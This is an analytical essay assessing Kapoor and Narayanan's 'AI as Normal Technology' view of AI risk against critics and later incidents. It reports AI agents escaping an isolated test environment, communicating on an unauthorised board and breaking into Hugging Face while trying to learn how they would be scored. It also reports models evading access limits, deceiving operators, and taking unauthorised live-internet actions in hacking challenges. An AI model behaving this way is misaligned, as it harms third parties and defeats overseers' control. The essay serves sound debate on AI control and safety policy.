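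This works only if people limit what they let AI do. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that companies will feel an "ever-present temptation" to let AI do larger jobs from start to finish, and somebody had already given Replit's coding assistant enough access to delete a production database. An agent's capabilities can also give it power directly. One that is good enough at hacking can take access nobody gave it, and one that is good enough at persuasion can talk people into granting it.

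A lot therefore depends on their prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They predict the same for forecasting events such as elections. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 LessWrong post, counts predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those in their essay that are already false or soon will be.

The AI Futures Project accepts that outside controls will help while AI is close to human level, but it compares using them against a superintelligence to relying on ordinary web encryption against the Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. Spy agencies have good computer security too, but they still need to know whether their own staff are loyal. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect to face a superintelligence, because they doubt that AI will become meaningfully more capable than people who are using AI themselves.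 If they are wrong, their case for control without alignment is much weaker.

### Waymo and the market for safety

Kapoor also expects companies that deploy risky AI to face a backlash that forces them to invest in safety. In the talk, he cited Waymo, which he said leads the self-driving market because of its focus on safety, while competitors that prioritised safety less have mostly dropped out. According to the essay, Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. The essay also describes Tesla as aggressive, and as facing lawsuits and regulators but still competing.

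These are four companies in one industry, where crashes are easy to see and to blame on the car. The authorities, not customers, took away Cruise's licence. Narayanan and Kapoor say regulation played a "small but helpful" part, which seems too modest given how much their argument relies on the loss of that licence. They contrast self-driving cars with social media, where harms are hard to trace to an algorithm, TikTok pushed its rivals towards feeds with more algorithmic recommendations, and regulators were slow to act.

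The chatbot Grok looks more like social media than Waymo. After an untested update in mid-2025, it called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X and posted abuse for hours. The AI Futures Project points out that the company took Grok down briefly, and that millions of people then went back to asking it factual questions.

For market discipline to work, everyone must also survive the failure. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a company whose AI agent controlled almost every consumer device might do catastrophic damage before it went out of business. They see this as a reason to stop any company from becoming that dominant.

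### Why he calls misalignment speculative

Towards the end of the talk, Dave Hansen, who runs the non-profit Authors Alliance, asked why the essay calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk. Kapoor answered that "we actually have no way of collecting evidence" to prove or disprove it. He added that if people do their work well, they should never have the data to estimate it.

In the essay, he and Narayanan had defined the term differently, calling a risk speculative if nobody knows whether its true value is zero and further research could settle the matter. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the question. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because more observation is unlikely to remove the uncertainty.

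The written definition is better because it treats misalignment as something to investigate, as astronomers did with the asteroid, and fits the essay's advice that governments should prioritize reducing uncertainty. The spoken definition creates a problem for Kapoor, because if real-world evidence can come only from a disaster, the lack of such evidence isn't reassuring.

Kapoor did discuss one attempt to gather evidence, by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. It places them in what he called a "make believe world" to see whether they try to break out. He appreciated the effort but said such testing was in its infancy and the set-ups were contrived, unlike the way companies deploy AI. He is right that these tests can't measure how often a deployed system would misbehave, or whether outside safeguards would stop it. But they can show that a system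 can deceive its operators and sometimes does, which is part of what people fear. Narayanan and Kapoor had accepted in April 2025 that leading models showed some deception, and had called it "a mere engineering problem".

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument against catastrophe is that a badly behaved system would never get far enough to cause one. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. This works for a clumsy system, but one that behaved well until it had enough power would pass every early test. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI also helps people detect deception and that developers can examine a system's internals, but they give no evidence that detection will keep pace with deception.

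The AI Futures Project calls the whole category incoherent. It points out that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too, with the middle half of Metaculus estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 running from 16% to 40%. It also notes that in early 2020 some people thought a Covid pandemic unlikely because the prediction rested on unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread as easily outside China as inside it. The project argues that being very uncertain about a danger is no reason to act as if one were safe.

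The principle is sound, but Covid is an awkward parallel. By March 2020 people had case counts that anyone could extrapolate and the record of earlier pandemics, and AI takeover has no equivalent of either. Narayanan and Kapoor do favour acting to build resilience, which means preparing society for shocks it can't predict. They think better cybersecurity and protection for critical infrastructure would help against misaligned AI too. The dispute is over burdensome measures that make sense only if the risk is high.

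### Bioweapons and the nuclear analogy

Frazier asked why people shouldn't worry about AI-assisted bioweapons. Kapoor said he and his colleagues had looked into this when the Biden administration was worried about openly released models. A model could give a terrorist instructions, but they found very similar instructions in school biology textbooks and on Wikipedia. He considered AI's own contribution small, and said that getting the materials and equipment, such as a tabletop DNA synthesiser, is much harder than getting instructions. He would therefore aim the main defences at that step, by screening buyers and investigating suspicious orders, and he was glad that President Biden's executive order had strengthened such screening.

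Screening is worthwhile whether or not a terrorist uses AI, so the proposal meets Kapoor's own test for policy under uncertainty. His case for worrying less about the models is weaker. A capable model might explain why a particular experiment failed, which a textbook can't do, and Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise how much practical knowledge is never written down. Kapoor also qualified his judgement, saying he wasn't so concerned "at least at the time". *AI is not normal technology* treats biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk from AI.

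The essay's general argument against relying on a model's safeguards is that models lack context. A model asked for a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so email filters have to catch the fraud. But some biological requests are suspicious in almost any context, and a government could require both safeguards in models and checks on materials.

Kapoor's position rests on a wider objection to treating AI like nuclear weapons. Governments have tried to stop nuclear weapons from spreading by restricting the materials and keeping control in a few hands. Kapoor said that if AI is a general-purpose technology, concentrated power over it is one of the main dangers, so the same policy would make things worse. He and Narayanan add in the essay that defenders need capable AI to find weaknesses in their own systems, while determined attackers could train their own models.

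In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor had claimed, without arguing for it, that restrictions would probably increase existential risk. This argument partly fills that gap, but it mainly shows that restrictions would do harm if AI is normal. They concede that the opposite policy, encouraging open models, could release a superintelligence that nobody can control. They also leave military AI out of their analysis. The AI Futures Project counts the military among the three most important adopters, along with governments and AI companies, and notes that the US Defense Department had just signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies.

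When Frazier asked what he would do as America's "AI czar", Kapoor proposed more transparency from developers and a legal safe harbour for outside researchers. People who test AI products, himself included, risk legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US copyright law. He also wanted rules for particular fields. He treated the harm chatbots have done to vulnerable teenagers as a product safety issue, for which companies have obligations, and cited OpenAI's parental controls as one response. On the Carnegie India podcast, he had also proposed cybersecurity preparedness, protection for the unemployed and wider access to AI tools.

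### Common ground with AI 2027

Some of these policies appeal to people who expect superintelligence soon. Kapoor debated Lifland in public on 6 May 2025. According to dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, both wanted more transparency about what models can do, and both wanted governments to prepare better for shocks such as job losses. Kapoor thought people would keep the job of monitoring AI, but Lifland expected AI to take over that job too.

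At a workshop that July, Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027* and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. They thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 but still sometimes fail to book a flight in 2029. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that no current system should have autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government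 decisions. They all thought it would be dangerous for a company to make rapid advances in AI secretly.

For Kapoor, whose essay had called misalignment the most speculative of the risks it covered, this was a substantial commitment. It is consistent with his distinction between capability and power, since withholding power is the precaution he had recommended all along. The Asterisk statement also records what still divided the two groups:

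| Question | Kapoor and Narayanan | Authors of *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| How could strong AGI arise? | Only through long feedback from real-world use | Probably within a decade, once AI automates AI research |
| What do high benchmark scores show? | Little about how easily AI can automate a job | Some tests are important evidence of progress towards automated AI research |
| What would limit self-improvement? | Outside bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data | Too little to prevent a rapid rise in capability |
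| What protects people from very advanced AI? | Mainly outside controls, with alignment as a help | Alignment, because other controls will probably fail |

The statement gives the normal-technology view a clearer test than the September guide did. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its development. But both groups thought it would probably not arrive before 2029, so until then they could agree about much of what they saw and still disagree about where it was leading. Kapoor and Kokotajlo were still arguing about that in June 2026, when Hard Fork (2026) released their joint appearance at its live show in San Francisco.

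## Since April 2026: Claude Mythos and the test of events

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public. The company said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. It offered the model only to selected partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to give the software industry time to prepare. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that reasoning the same day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project. Anthropic also published a 244-page system card, a document describing the model's abilities and safety tests. According to *Claude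 Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had never before published a system card for a model it was not selling.

### The fuzzing comparison

Six days later the journalist Timothy B. Lee released an interview with Kapoor about Mythos on Lee's podcast, *AI Summer*. Mythos had found a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD. According to the show's summary, Kapoor compared the model to fuzzers, programs that find bugs by feeding software random input. He argued that fuzzers had caused similar alarm decades earlier but had ended up helping defenders more than attackers.

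He and Narayanan explained why in May, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Fuzzers and related tools, which anyone can download, have for years found flaws at a scale no person can match. Defenders still ended up with the advantage, partly because they have deeper access to their own systems than outsiders do. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default, and they admit that earlier transitions were rough. For a while, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

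Some early evidence fitted the comparison. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #165* that by late April Mozilla, where Kapoor was a senior fellow, had used Mythos to fix 271 bugs in its Firefox browser. Mozilla rated the model as highly as the world's best security researchers, but said a person looking in the right place could have found any of the bugs.

However, a fuzzer mostly reports that a program has crashed, and somebody still has to work out whether an attacker could use the crash. Mythos could do much of that work too. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in discovering them. So Kapoor's comparison works best for discovering flaws, where Mythos's lead was less certain. It is weaker for exploiting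 them, because an attacker needs a working attack, while a defender can often repair a flaw without one.

### Resilience or restriction

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote the May essay in reply to Thompson, who accepts their account of slow economic change but not their view of the risks. He thinks AI is abnormal because it develops dangerous abilities that its makers don't foresee, and that this could justify "extraordinary" rules against selling some products. They answer that an intervention is more extraordinary the more it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Each of these raises the standard of justification but doesn't rule out the intervention.

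They doubt that governments could keep dangerous AI capabilities from spreading. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, while the main techniques for building AI are widely known. They put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. To preserve that gap, a government would have to restrict open models, then ordinary paid access, and perhaps research. They cite the US government's attempts to restrict encryption, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid those limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

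Keeping the model restricted soon proved hard. Within weeks of the announcement, members of a private online forum gained access to Mythos without permission, apparently to play with it. On 9 June Anthropic itself released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5. Its safeguards send some requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026).

But a few months can help someone who has thousands of flaws to repair. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricted access might help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders time if companies and governments do it well. They call Project Glasswing "important but insufficient". Their priority is resilience. For cybersecurity, that means AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, and rewards for people who report flaws,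 including flaws outside technology companies' products.

Their economic argument fits awkwardly with their security argument here. They expect AI to change the economy slowly because organisations take a long time to adopt new tools. As they acknowledge, an attacker doesn't have to wait for that. Slow adoption is reassuring about jobs but worrying for security, because a hospital does have to wait. They also say the US federal government is poor at the coordination that resilience needs. That is a fair explanation of why resilience has had so little investment, but it also makes their preferred policy less likely to arrive in time.

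Their criteria also fit misuse better than loss of control. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, as *Reason* reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). The May essay predates the bill. Such a ban would clearly be precautionary, but it would go through Congress and restrict the companies that would be responsible if they lost control of their systems. Someone who accepts all three criteria could therefore find it less extraordinary than an executive order against open models.

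### Attack and defence by December

By mid-November, the number of software vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI and found that the share attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The steady share is some support for Kapoor. But on these figures the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled, from under 700 to about 1,400.

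Fixing the flaws has been slower than finding them. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, which means about 4% were fixed, *Infosecurity Magazine* reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). Fuzzing made software safer because developers fixed what the tools found, and repeating that will take more than better detection.

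The most striking result came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In April, Mythos Preview had become the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. On 1 December the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that the two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

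The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. So the test can't show how often such an attack would succeed against a company with an alert security team. But the institute had hardened the network and had not planted a way in, and both models did original security research to get through. Hardening is the remedy Kapoor recommends, and here it wasn't enough without active defence. $168 is also cheap for a defender. A company with access to these models could have them attack a copy of its own network and then repair whatever they found, as Kapoor and Narayanan proposed in May.

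### Control or alignment

The Mythos system card described cases where the model got around limits on its access. According to the *AI Summer* summary, Kapoor read these as failures of control (the safeguards outside the model) rather than alignment. He wanted people to harden software and networks generally, whatever the source of an attack. He has long held this view. *At a glance*, a list of Narayanan and Kapoor's main essays, includes one from March 2024 that likens a model nobody can misuse to a computer nobody can use for bad things.

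An ordinary computer doesn't look for ways around its restrictions, though, and neither does a fuzzer. That difference is central to a criticism from the same month as the interview. The philosopher Seth Lazar had distinguished two meanings of "normal technology". AI could be intrinsically normal, with properties like those of other technologies, or extrinsically normal, subject to the same social and political constraints. Lazar found the first implausible and the second much more plausible, and suspected that Kapoor and Narayanan mainly meant the second. Zvi considered the first already disproved by what AI can do and called it a "zombie claim". He thought the second was false too, but granted that the question was still open and said he would be happy to be wrong.

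Lazar's reading is fairer to what Kapoor and Narayanan have written, but the two meanings are hard to separate when discussing control. If a system can find its own way past a restriction, its unusual properties affect how well ordinary constraints work.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet, and had loosened their normal safeguards to see their full capabilities. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI failed to notice for several days, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. The known damage was limited. Hugging Face said the intruder had accessed several credentials and some internal datasets, but it found no evidence of changes to its public models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the model mainly responsible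 was a research prototype the company had never intended to release.

Many experts saw a failure of control. In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, said that people had decided to switch off the safeguards and that talk of rogue AI deflected some of the criticism from the company. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Stephen Casper of Harvard said OpenAI seemed to have isolated and monitored the agents poorly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, disputed the claim that the agents had merely done as they were told. He said hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to complete the task, even if the agents had no malicious goals of their own.

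The fullest outside evidence came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers spent a week at OpenAI, according to the journalist Mathew Ingram. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how OpenAI would score them, whereas early reports said they wanted the answers to the test.

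This evidence fits the control reading, since better isolation and monitoring could have prevented the break-in, although these measures would not have changed what the agents were trying to do. It also shows misalignment in the plain sense, because hundreds of agents pursued their task by means that OpenAI had not intended. The incident was therefore a failure of both control and alignment, which the podcast's summary presents as alternatives. METR's findings don't support the idea that the agents were seeking power or meant harm. They do weaken the distinction Kapoor drew in January between capability and power, since the agents used their capabilities to gain access that OpenAI had withheld.

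Hugging Face's response to the intrusion supports another part of his case. The company used a Chinese open model to fight it, and its co-founder Thomas Wolf said afterwards that defenders need wide access to nearly the best tools within hours or even minutes. Platformer explains that the Trump administration had made American companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release. It also warns that an open model as capable as Mythos might help hackers more than defenders, because no company could suspend an attacker's account.

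### Is misalignment still speculative?

Kapoor had said in January that there was no way to collect evidence for or against catastrophic misalignment. By the autumn there was at least evidence of smaller failures outside contrived tests. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier, quotes a UK AI Security Institute report on a hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times with several models. In ten runs, or about 8%, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

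Nobody can turn that 8% into a probability of extinction, because it comes from one challenge and mostly from one model, and the institute had asked the agents to hack something. But in 2024 Kapoor and Narayanan had contrasted AI with asteroids, whose small impacts let scientists estimate the frequency of large ones. AI now has the beginnings of a record of small failures. "AI as Normal Technology" defines a speculative risk as one that may or may not be real, where further research could settle the question. Misalignment still fits that definition because no theory yet connects the small failures to large ones. Kapoor's spoken claim that no evidence is possible is much harder to defend.

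### Can AI do its own research?

Kapoor and Narayanan had conceded in 2025 that their thesis was more likely to fail if AI began to build better AI. They took up that possibility in August 2026 in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They argued that the usual tests cover narrow tasks with easily checked answers, unlike much of AI research.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the study behind the essay, Kapoor and his colleagues tried another method. They gave agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions.

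Using unpublished papers was a good precaution because it kept the agents from looking up the answers, a problem Kapoor had found in earlier benchmarks. But two papers are a small sample, and graders who have spent months on one approach may undervalue another. The study also predates stronger models such as Claude Fable 5.2. A larger uncertainty is how much open-ended research AI would have to do to speed up AI development. If engineering takes up most of the time between one model and the next, agents that can do all of it could speed up development considerably, even with people still choosing the research questions.
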